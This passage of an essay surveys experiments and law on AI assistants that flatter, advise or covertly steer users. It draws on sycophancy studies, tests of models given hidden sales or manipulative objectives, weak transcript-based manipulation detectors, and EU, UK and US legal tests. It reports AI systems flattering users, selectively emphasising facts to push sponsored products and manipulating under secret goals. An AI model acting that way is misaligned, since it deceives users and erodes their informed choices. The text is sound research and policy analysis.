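In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers who had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

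Among the people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a friend talking in person may well be more persuasive than a debater who is typing.

### What better persuasion shows about harm

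A change of opinion isn't in itself a setback to a person's interests. They may be right to start agreeing with a policy, or glad to have given 15 pence more to a children's charity. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because people may change their minds after a conversation for good reasons as well as bad ones.

How the AI persuaded people is more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Whether listeners felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Rational persuasion is supposed to succeed only if the evidence survives examination, but nobody can examine 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. Giving listeners so many reasons may therefore work partly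 by exhausting their judgement, even if each reason is sound.

Human debaters who made more claims were also more persuasive, and listeners didn't check their claims either. At a human pace, the AI was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. This suggests that it does what human persuaders do, only more of it. The findings therefore support the view that AI and human advisers have the same kind of influence, but count against the view that they have the same amount. When the advice is slanted, a more persuasive adviser will change more decisions for the worse.

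### Secret commissions

The law already treats some human advisers more strictly than friends and salespeople. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a company director, has undertaken to act for someone else and owes that person single-minded loyalty. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the UK Supreme Court explained that fiduciaries must not profit from their position, or put themselves where their interests conflict with their client's, unless the client gives fully informed consent.

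A secret commission is a payment to a fiduciary without the knowledge and consent of the person they act for. Suppose a collector employs an agent to buy paintings, and a gallery secretly pays the agent 5,000 pounds for choosing one of its pictures. The picture is worth what the collector paid, and he loves it. A&O Shearman's *No bribery or breach of fiduciary duty* explains that the victim of such a payment can claim either the amount of the bribe or damages for any loss. The collector has no loss, but he can claim the 5,000 pounds without having to show how the payment affected the agent's thinking.

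The agent also can't keep the money by proving that it made no difference. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to change the rule that fiduciaries can't keep such profits even if they would have made them anyway. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits*, fiduciaries can't defend themselves by showing that the client would have agreed if asked, though a court may let them keep something for hard work and skill.

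In a similar US case, an investment adviser secretly bought shares, recommended them to clients as long-term investments, and sold its own when the price rose. The Supreme Court held in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) that the regulator could obtain an order forcing the adviser to disclose the practice. According to Justia's summary, the regulator did not have to prove that the adviser intended to injure clients or had actually injured them.

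Under these rules, the court looks at what the adviser gained, regardless of whether the client would otherwise have been better off, which is the test under the comparative account of harm. One can object that this gives the client a windfall, and Wilde, in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, questions at least part of the court's reasoning in *Rukhadze*. The rules are usually defended as a deterrent. Clients can rarely prove what an adviser would have done without the bribe, so a rule that required proof would let most bribed advisers keep the money.

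### What the steered buyer could claim

Suppose the laptop maker paid the company behind the assistant 30 dollars for the buyer's purchase, and the buyer lost nothing. If the company were her fiduciary, it would still owe her the 30 dollars. It couldn't argue in its defense that she might have picked that laptop anyway, and nobody would have to find out what the payment did inside the model. This is close to the position that she was wronged without being harmed, and it shows that courts can attach a definite sum to such a wrong.

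It is much less certain whether a court would treat the company as her fiduciary. In *Hopcraft*, car dealers arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders, which they disclosed only partly or not at all. The judges held that the dealers were not fiduciaries, because everyone could see that a dealer wants to sell a car. They said that an offer to find the best deal is not an offer to act altruistically. Even a contractual duty to give disinterested advice would not have been enough for a claim of bribery.

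The company would say that it is like the dealers, since everyone knows that a business has to make money. The buyer could answer that a car dealer is visibly selling cars, while her assistant did not appear to be selling laptops. That is a real difference, and the court accepted that someone with a duty to give disinterested advice can be a fiduciary. But she would have to show that the company had taken on such a duty, which it probably disclaims in its terms of service.

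One of the car buyers, Marcus Johnson, did get the commission back, under a law against unfair credit agreements. His dealer's commission was 55% of the total charge for credit, and the paperwork gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, when one lender had the right of first refusal. The judges also said that failing to disclose a commission doesn't always make an agreement unfair. The steered buyer couldn't use that law because she took out no loan, but the reasoning fits her complaint, because the judges gave heavy weight to the false impression of impartial choice.

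### Extending the duty to AI assistants

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) proposes holding conversational agents to a fiduciary standard. Erickson argues that a company that designs an assistant to talk like a person, remember its user and give advice on intimate matters invites the kind of trust people place in a doctor or lawyer, and so should accept similar duties. The company would have to put users' interests ahead of keeping them talking, and protect what they reveal. It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, remove them or have the assistant decline to answer. For example, if payday lenders fund a platform, its assistant should mention this when someone asks about small-business loans.

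Erickson answers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. This seems right, and it avoids the dispute about whether assistants have intentions. Erickson answers the worry that the standard is unworkable by arguing that law firms and medical practices could have said the same, yet they manage. This second reply is weaker, because lawyers and doctors work in limited fields and their clients pay for the care they take, whereas a free assistant answers questions about everything.

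The remaining objection is that a loyal assistant might become bossy and, for example, refuse to discuss vaping because it is unhealthy. Erickson thinks the assistant should refuse only egregious requests and otherwise advise and warn, but admits that it will be hard to decide which requests are egregious.

The judges in *Hopcraft* thought it normally inappropriate to expect a commercial party to put its own interests second, which suggests a further difficulty. Erickson could reply that the dealers never pretended to be anyone's confidant. On that reasoning, a company could escape the duty by making its assistant less friendly and openly describing it as a sales service. That might be a good result, since users would know to give its recommendations less weight.

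Disclosure may also help users less than Erickson hopes. When Salvi and colleagues warned readers that the chat model would promote some books, and labelled those books as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Disclosing a payment gives users much less reason to say that the company wronged them, but if the sponsored product is worse, most of those who would have lost money without disclosure will still lose it.

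Another problem is that a duty to serve the frightened smoker's best interests could be read as permitting the exaggeration, or even requiring it if nothing milder would have made her quit. Most patients would not want a doctor who reasoned like that. A fiduciary standard for assistants would therefore need to include a duty to tell users the truth, even when a lie would be better for them.

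## What experiments have found about users who are influenced

Several large experiments have measured how AI systems that flatter, advise or steer people affect their beliefs, choices and moods. Whether a result shows harm depends partly on what one counts as harm and partly on the comparison group.

### Approval after a quarrel

The flattered writer asked about a story, but many users ask an assistant whether they behaved badly towards someone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng and colleagues published in the journal *Science* in March 2026, is about users like these. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do, using another model to judge the replies. They used three sets of prompts:

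- 3,027 general requests for advice. Humans who answered such requests endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed 47% of them.

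Cheng and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The three figures average 49, so this seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the verdict had gone against the poster, though individual readers may well have sided with some of the posters.

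In July 2026, *Science* printed a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University criticising the comparison with humans, along with a reply from Cheng and colleagues. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, by Simanaitis, quotes both at length. Meng argued that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter. Cheng and colleagues answered that any single human baseline is imperfect, because users treat the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral judge. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the dispute, and judgements from paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether people closer to the user would have differed from the models more or less.

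Meng has a point. The human answers to the general requests came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and few people's friends are as blunt as a popular Reddit comment. But a popular comment isn't necessarily good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, which reports two studies with 210 participants, experts ranked advice from models above top-voted Reddit advice, both overall and on effectiveness and warmth. So a model can approve of users more often than Reddit commenters do and still give better advice. Meng's criticism mostly concerns how unusual AI flattery is. It does little to weaken the findings about how flattery affects people, because Cheng and colleagues tested that by comparing one AI reply with another.

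The three experiments included 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an approving or disapproving model over eight rounds. The table shows how many points higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

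| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to make amends fell by about 10% in the live chat, compared with 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes. A 10% fall is still large for one short conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

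Labelling a reply as written by an AI made participants trust it less, but didn't reduce how much its approval affected them. Approval affected people more if they thought the adviser was objective.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. The researchers considered neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval. Suppose willingness to make amends averages 5.0 after disapproval and 4.5 after approval. If it would also have been 4.5 with no conversation, the flattery had no effect and the criticism increased willingness. On the comparative account, the experiments therefore show at most that flattery leaves people worse off than criticism would, not that it leaves them worse off than no conversation would.

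Even that requires a further inference, because nobody checked later whether the participants lost friends. Some quarrels are also best left alone. If a missing apology hurts anyone, it may hurt the other person more than the user.

Someone who thinks false belief is itself a harm can more easily count the imagined disputes as cases of harm, provided the forum's verdicts were right. The live chats are less clear because no outsider had judged those conflicts. If a participant had behaved well, the approving model would have been right and the disapproving one would have misled them. Those who think flattery wrongs users care mainly about whether the approval was a false answer to a sincere question, and less about the size of its effect. Participants said they were 13% more likely to return to the approving model, which gives some support to the argument from dependence. But they reported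 this intention after one encounter, and dependence takes longer to develop.

### Hidden objectives

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. For example, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady investment fund and a risky one. Some discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one side. In one version, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group instead read cards, which the researchers had also slanted.

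The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy studies, where 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one when the instructions asked for them, compared with 8.8% when the model had only the hidden goal. Yet both versions of the model changed minds on policy about equally well, and both did so more than the cards. In finance, the conversations again changed minds more than the cards did, and participants who had them were also more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. Asking for manipulative cues made the model more effective only at strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards. In health, the model with only the hidden goal strengthened people's opinions less often than the cards did.

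Participants were less likely to move towards the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged other people. Fear may put people off, or the model may have used it when participants were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the frightened smoker needed an exaggeration.

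Because the cards were slanted too, the studies measure how much more a slanted conversation influences people than slanted reading does. If the cards changed 20% of minds and the model 26%, the reported effect would reflect only the difference and understate the model's total influence. But most of these changes were not losses, because each fund and health supplement had advantages and drawbacks. The comparative account therefore doesn't count them as harms. The researchers treat changed opinions only as a stand-in for harm, and they consider the manipulative cues harmful whatever happens next. The 8.8% figure also matters for the view that users are wronged, because a company that gives its assistant a secret sales target now has reason to expect some manipulation even if it forbids deception.

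*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an earlier trial with 233 people, comes closer to testing for a loss because some of its options were plainly worse than others. It compared AI systems that had hidden objectives with a neutral one, in financial and emotional decisions. People who talked to the manipulative systems were significantly more likely to move towards harmful options and away from the best one. The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody lost anything, but if people had acted on those preferences, the result would count as harm under nearly every position.

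*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied a more natural setting, advice on everyday problems. In the experiment, 1,035 people sought advice from GPT-4o on subjects such as loneliness, investing and data privacy. Depending on the group, the model had a harmful hidden aim (such as making a lonely user more dependent on AI), a benign hidden aim or none. People's agreement with a related statement moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average, counting movement in either direction.

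Shen and colleagues then ran the conversations through existing tools for detecting manipulation. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness rather than a count of tactics, was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). This agrees with what Akbulut and colleagues found about cues. It also makes harm hard to measure from transcripts, because how manipulative a conversation looks may reveal little about how far it shifted the user's beliefs. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so the shifts may not have lasted.

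The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how a model can steer someone without obvious tricks. The models praised nearly every sponsored book, but the techniques most closely associated with success were adding caveats and warnings to the other books or describing them in flat, unappealing terms. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and the models rarely made things up. If the steered buyer's assistant behaved like this, her most important false belief would be about the laptop she didn't buy. She would have no reason to investigate that laptop, because everything she was told about it could have been true.

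Pointing out such tactics as they happen seems to help a great deal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* introduces software that labels a model's tactics during the conversation, explains them and names the aim they may serve. Researchers tested it on 488 people who were getting advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards that objective than those who didn't. This is good evidence that the influence depended on people not recognising it, which is what worries defenders of autonomy about hidden influence. The experiment had no honest model for comparison, though, so the labels may have helped people judge the advice, or they may have made people distrust everything the model said, including the parts that were true.

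### Following advice on personal problems

Most of these experiments ended within minutes of the conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers measured everyone's well-being before the conversation, immediately after it, and again two to three weeks later, when about 95% of participants returned.

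Three quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake, as 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe followed it. In the control group, where the conversation also often produced suggestions, 59.5% of participants reported following them.

Right after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower among people who had discussed a problem than among those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared (−0.02 on the researchers' scale, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Because an average can miss serious harm to a few people, the researchers also counted how many participants had newly crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety. About 6 to 8% had, and the rate was similar whatever they had discussed.

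On the comparative account, this result is fairly reassuring, at least about a single conversation. But everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the results don't show whether people who got advice were better or worse off than they would have been without a chatbot. The trial also tested ordinary advice, not flattery or steering, and a safety filter blocked the few replies that looked harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these replies. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice.

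How readily people acted on the advice is the important result for the argument from power. If three quarters of users follow an assistant's advice on personal matters after 20 minutes, whoever controls that advice has considerable influence over their lives. The trial doesn't show that people would follow slanted advice as readily. In an exploratory analysis, an overall score for sycophancy didn't predict whether participants followed the advice, but flattery taken separately did.

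Some evidence suggests that people still pay attention to reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the justification was bad. This counts against the idea that users simply stop using their own judgement, although a slanted assistant will usually offer plausible reasons.

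### Conversations outside the laboratory

Experiments have to avoid dangerous subjects and vulnerable people, but ordinary use of AI involves both. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, during one week of December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the four researchers. They used other models to read the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

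The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. This definition is unusually close to the view that losing autonomy or true beliefs is a harm. Since the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an assistant that confirms a delusion creates a severe potential for false belief.

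Such severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, but at that rate an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 of them daily. The most common cause was the assistant agreeing with what the user already thought. The assistant making something up was a much less common cause. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

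The study found that in 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720 of the 1.5 million, the user had clearly adopted a false belief or acted on it. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had written for them. Many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the conversations with signs that a user had adopted a false belief also received more approval than average. This supports the earlier point that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing bad has happened.

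The study has no comparison group, which matters most for the comparative account. Someone already convinced that the neighbours were spying on them might have ended the same friendships without an assistant's encouragement. The lost money and broken relationships are real damage, but the transcripts can't show how much of it the assistant caused. This is less of a problem for someone who thinks false belief is a harm, but they still need to know whether the assistant produced the belief or merely failed to correct it. The users who regretted sending a message give the clearest evidence of harm, because they judged by their own values that sending it was a mistake.

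The true rates could be higher or lower. Users who regret following advice may never tell the assistant, so Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual disempowerment a likely lower bound. But the models that classified the conversations made mistakes, and because these events are so rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of conversations could inflate the count considerably.

### How little a finding of no damage proves

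A study may find no damage because there was none, or because it was too small to find one. Statisticians describe the second possibility in terms of power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. For a simple comparison of the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% level of significance and 0.84 to a power of 80%. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a study needs about 6,300 people in each group. With 400 in each, roughly the size of the groups in the book experiment, it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2.

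A difference of 0.05 standard deviations can matter across a large population. Suppose that well-being follows a bell curve and that the lowest 10% of people are in serious difficulty. If everyone's well-being fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about 10.9% would be below the same line. Among 100 million users, that is 900,000 more people in serious difficulty. These people would have been close to the line already, and the typical loss would still be small.

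Researchers need fewer people if they measure everyone's well-being beforehand. If well-being before and after has a correlation of 0.8, the number needed falls to about 2,300 in each group. Luettgau and colleagues did this, so their interval is fairly narrow. If one unit on their scale is about one standard deviation, as is common for scores of this type, their results suggest that an average loss much larger than 0.07 standard deviations is unlikely, but a loss of 0.05 is quite possible. The trial is therefore good evidence that one such conversation doesn't leave the typical person noticeably worse off for weeks, but weak evidence against a small effect.

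Rare harms are even easier to miss. If an assistant led users to a seriously false belief in one conversation in 2,000, which is close to the rate in the Claude study, a trial with 2,302 conversations would contain about one such case on average and would have roughly a one in three chance of containing none. A researcher who did find one could hardly tell whether the assistant had caused it.

A larger trial would not be any better at detecting harms that take years to develop. If five years of praise would gradually ruin the flattered writer's judgement, a three-week study will miss it, however many writers take part. The systems also change in the meantime. GPT-4o, which gave the advice in the British trial, came out in May 2024 and is now an old model. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI systems improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge.

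### Measuring true belief and autonomy

Most of the experiments on hidden objectives measured whether people changed their minds, but few checked whether the new opinion was more accurate. Anyone who counts false belief as a harm needs that second measurement, which is easiest to make where questions have known answers. In the writer's case, researchers could randomly assign authors to an honest assistant, a flattering one or none, then compare each author's opinion of their own story with the average rating experienced editors gave it. The group with no assistant would also supply the neutral condition missing from the experiments on quarrels.

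A study like this could also test for dependence by having participants judge unfamiliar stories without help after six months. If those who had used the flattering assistant had become worse than the others at telling good stories from bad ones, the flattery would have damaged their judgement.

Autonomy is harder to measure because people mean different things by it, but three kinds of evidence would help. One is whether people know what influenced them. In the book experiment, few readers noticed that the openly persuasive model was biased. About 80% of the products those few named were in fact sponsored, so readers usually missed the sponsorship because they didn't suspect any bias.

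Experiments can also test whether people respond to the quality of the reasons they hear. Researchers can give some people good arguments and others bad arguments for the same advice, as Landes and colleagues did. If both groups follow the advice equally often, the assistant is influencing them by some means other than the quality of its arguments. Repeating the test with a flattering assistant could show whether praise makes people less careful.

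Researchers can also tell people the facts afterwards and see what they do. This comes close to Tarsney's test, which depends on what users would endorse if they were well informed. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, most readers who had kept their book still wanted it. But the readers learned only which books were sponsored. A better experiment would also give them fair descriptions of the books the model had played down and let them choose again. Readers who then switched would not have endorsed their first choice once better informed, even if they had been content with it.

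A simpler experiment would suit the smoker's case. Researchers could give some smokers accurate figures and others exaggerated ones, then count how many in each group had quit a year later. An ethics committee would probably not let them frighten people with false figures. If it did, researchers would learn whether exaggeration generally works better than the truth, and so how likely it is that this smoker needed the exaggeration to quit.

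### What better data would leave undecided

In a hypothetical flawless study, a million people buy one of two equally good laptops, half of them on advice that was secretly paid for. Ten years later, the two halves are equally healthy, rich and content, and nobody in the steered half has ever suspected anything. A hedonist would conclude that the steering harmed none of them, but someone who values autonomy for its own sake would conclude that it harmed half a million people very slightly. More measurements would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about every measurement.

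Researchers can't use an experiment to determine the right baseline, or whose scores to use when an assistant has changed what people want. They can ask buyers how much they value battery life before and after talking to the assistant, but they would still need an argument for preferring one set of answers.

Whether the company wronged the buyer depends on what it owed her. Surveys can measure what users expect from an assistant, which matters because advice misleads people partly through what they reasonably assume about it. But even if surveys showed that most users had come to expect secret payments, that wouldn't by itself entitle companies to take them.

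## Whether laws and company rules should require proof of harm

People who disagree about whether steering harmed the buyer can still agree on a law against it, because a law can ban conduct without requiring proof of harm. Legislators banned drunk driving because it causes deaths. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, but a prosecutor only has to prove that the driver had drunk too much. Similarly, someone who thinks the buyer lost nothing may still want to ban secret payments because they will cost other buyers money. Even people who think all manipulation harms its target may want courts to act only on visible losses, because judges have no way to measure autonomy.

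### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned one kind of manipulation since February 2025. Breaking the ban can cost a company 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It applies to companies that sell, supply or use an AI system, and an authority has to show three things about the system:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
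2. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or in fact do so, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". As a result, people make decisions they would not otherwise have made.
3. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain each condition, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. An AI system may learn to manipulate, for instance, because people rate manipulative replies highly, which is also how assistants learn to flatter. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The distortion must be more than a minor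 influence, and authorities normally judge it by the likely effect on an average member of the group concerned.

The harms that count under the ban are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic. Loss of autonomy is not among them, although the European Commission cites protecting autonomy as a reason for the ban and warns against systems that reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". The reason for the ban is therefore broader than what an authority has to prove. Whether a harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count as significant.

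The steered buyer's case probably meets the first condition, because the assistant presented paid advice as impartial, and it may meet the second. It fails the third, because she got a suitable laptop at the normal price. Even a buyer who overpaid by 100 dollars would have difficulty meeting the third condition. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but also says that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant, so 20,000 buyers who lose 100 dollars each may not be enough, although together they lose two million dollars. An authority would have a better case against an assistant that secretly sold recommendations for pensions or mortgages, because that assistant would be likely to cause someone significant harm.

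The flattered writer's case fails at the second condition, because he made no decision for the flattery to distort.

The frightened smoker closely resembles an example in the European Commission's guidelines of a system that falls outside the ban. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, which causes them some discomfort and stress. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh the discomfort. Overall harm is assessed the same way under the comparative account. The Commission doesn't say whether the smokers agreed to subliminal messages. Consent does matter in another of its examples, where an app uses subliminal techniques to teach a language. The Commission does not consider the app manipulative if it is open about its methods and users can freely accept or refuse them.

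### Rules in the same legal system that need no damage

The 2026 amendments left the ban on manipulation unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two other bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material and one on systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

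The ban on intimate images depends on consent. An authority doesn't have to show that an image harmed the person in it, so the ban covers someone who never learns that the image exists, just as the nap wrongs an owner who never finds out. The law does limit companies' liability. It forbids a company to supply a system only if the system's purpose is to make such images, or if the company could foresee that result and lacked adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council mention lasting psychological harm among their reasons for the ban. They evidently thought such harm likely enough that nobody should have to prove it each time.

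European consumer law also protects the buyer without requiring her to prove a loss. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading consumers in ways likely to change what they buy. The European Commission points out that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, and that even accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a distorting way. The directive also bans, in all circumstances, search results that hide a payment for a higher ranking. A court would have to decide whether an assistant's recommendation is a search result, but the company did what that rule is meant to stop. The buyer may well have a case under this older directive even though she has none under the AI Act.

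### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The risk covers influence on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers must test for it, decide how much is acceptable, and reduce it if a model exceeds that level.

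Akbulut and colleagues say that the Code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That description fits Article 5 better than the Code. The Code does mention damage to democracy and fundamental rights, but a developer can fail to meet the Code's commitments before its model has influenced any users. They argue that testing should also cover a model's methods, because developers can reliably observe its behaviour before release.

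Cases involving one laptop or one short story are too small for the Code to cover. But if tests showed that a model could nearly triple sales of whatever it promoted, as the chat model did in the book experiment, its developer would have to ask what else the model could promote and to how many people.

### Unfairness and deception in the United States

The main American consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Unfairness and deception have different legal tests.

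A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The injury is usually to people's money, health or safety. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, but that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The 20,000 buyers who each lost 100 dollars therefore have a better case under this test than under Article 5. The original steered buyer has no case under it, because she suffered no such injury.

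A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices about a product. Leaving something out can be deceptive too. The buyer's case fits this test well, since many people would give a recommendation less weight if they knew the maker had paid for it.

The FTC brought a similar case in 2020 against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans. According to the agency, the site sold lenders higher positions in its rankings while claiming that payments didn't affect them, and posted fake reviews. The company agreed to pay $350,000. The complaint about the rankings rested on the false claim of impartiality, so the agency did not have to show that any student got a worse loan.

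In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC explains that no further proof is needed because injury exists if consumers would have chosen differently without the deception. By this reasoning, a finding that a point was material is also a finding that injury is likely. The FTC may be treating a misinformed choice as a harm in itself, or it may only be taking a shortcut, since people who choose on false information often end up with something worse and proving that for every customer would be hopeless.

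The other two users' cases show the limits of the deception test. The writer received a false opinion of his story, which wasn't a claim about any product. If the company had advertised its assistant as a source of honest criticism, the advertisement could be deceptive. In the smoker's case, the exaggeration would matter to the FTC if the company used it to sell nicotine patches. The agency could then act even though she was healthier, whereas under Article 5 her better health would probably decide the case in the company's favor.

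These tests govern cases that the FTC brings. A private person who sues for damages in federal court has to show a concrete injury, even if the company broke the law. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the false alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in the agency's files. The steered buyer would face a similar obstacle unless she persuaded a court that the company was her fiduciary and that the secret payment was itself an injury.

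### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wants the law to recognise a right not to be manipulated. Deception already covers a lot of manipulation, but some manipulation involves no false statement. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) gives two examples. A hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night!" without mentioning another $90 in compulsory fees, and a company promotes an expensive credit card by emphasising a very low introductory rate.

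Sunstein thinks people have a moral right against manipulation, but he is much more cautious about a legal one. In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft*, he warns that a general legal right could be vague and too broad, and notes that the law doesn't forbid lies as such. He would start by prohibiting particular practices, especially those that resemble theft. The book describes liars and deceivers as often thieves, who take people's money, time, votes or sympathy without their consent.

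Comparing manipulation to theft gives legislators a good reason to act against hidden fees, but it also brings back the idea of a loss. A buyer who overpaid by 100 dollars fits the comparison easily. The original buyer got a fair exchange for her money, so one would have to say that the company took her choice, which is much less definite than money. The writer might fit if the flattery were a way to take up more of his time.

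Sunstein accepts that manipulation is sometimes justified, for example when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. He also asks whether frightening pictures on cigarette packets are manipulative. A legal right not to be manipulated would need an exception for cases like these and the smoker's, or a definition that excluded them. Prohibiting specific practices one at a time avoids the need to decide which kinds of manipulation are acceptable all at once.

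### Developers' own rules

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these restrict manipulation and flattery whether or not harm follows. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Versions from 2025 were more specific and barred the assistant from flattering users or steering them in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing or selectively emphasising relevant facts. They also said that someone who asks for feedback needs a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise".

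The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people expect of their friends. It says that Claude should be tactful without being dishonest, and should not tell even white lies. It also rules out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Claude may appeal to people's emotions only in ways that are accurate and relevant. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not have it manipulate users against those users' interests.

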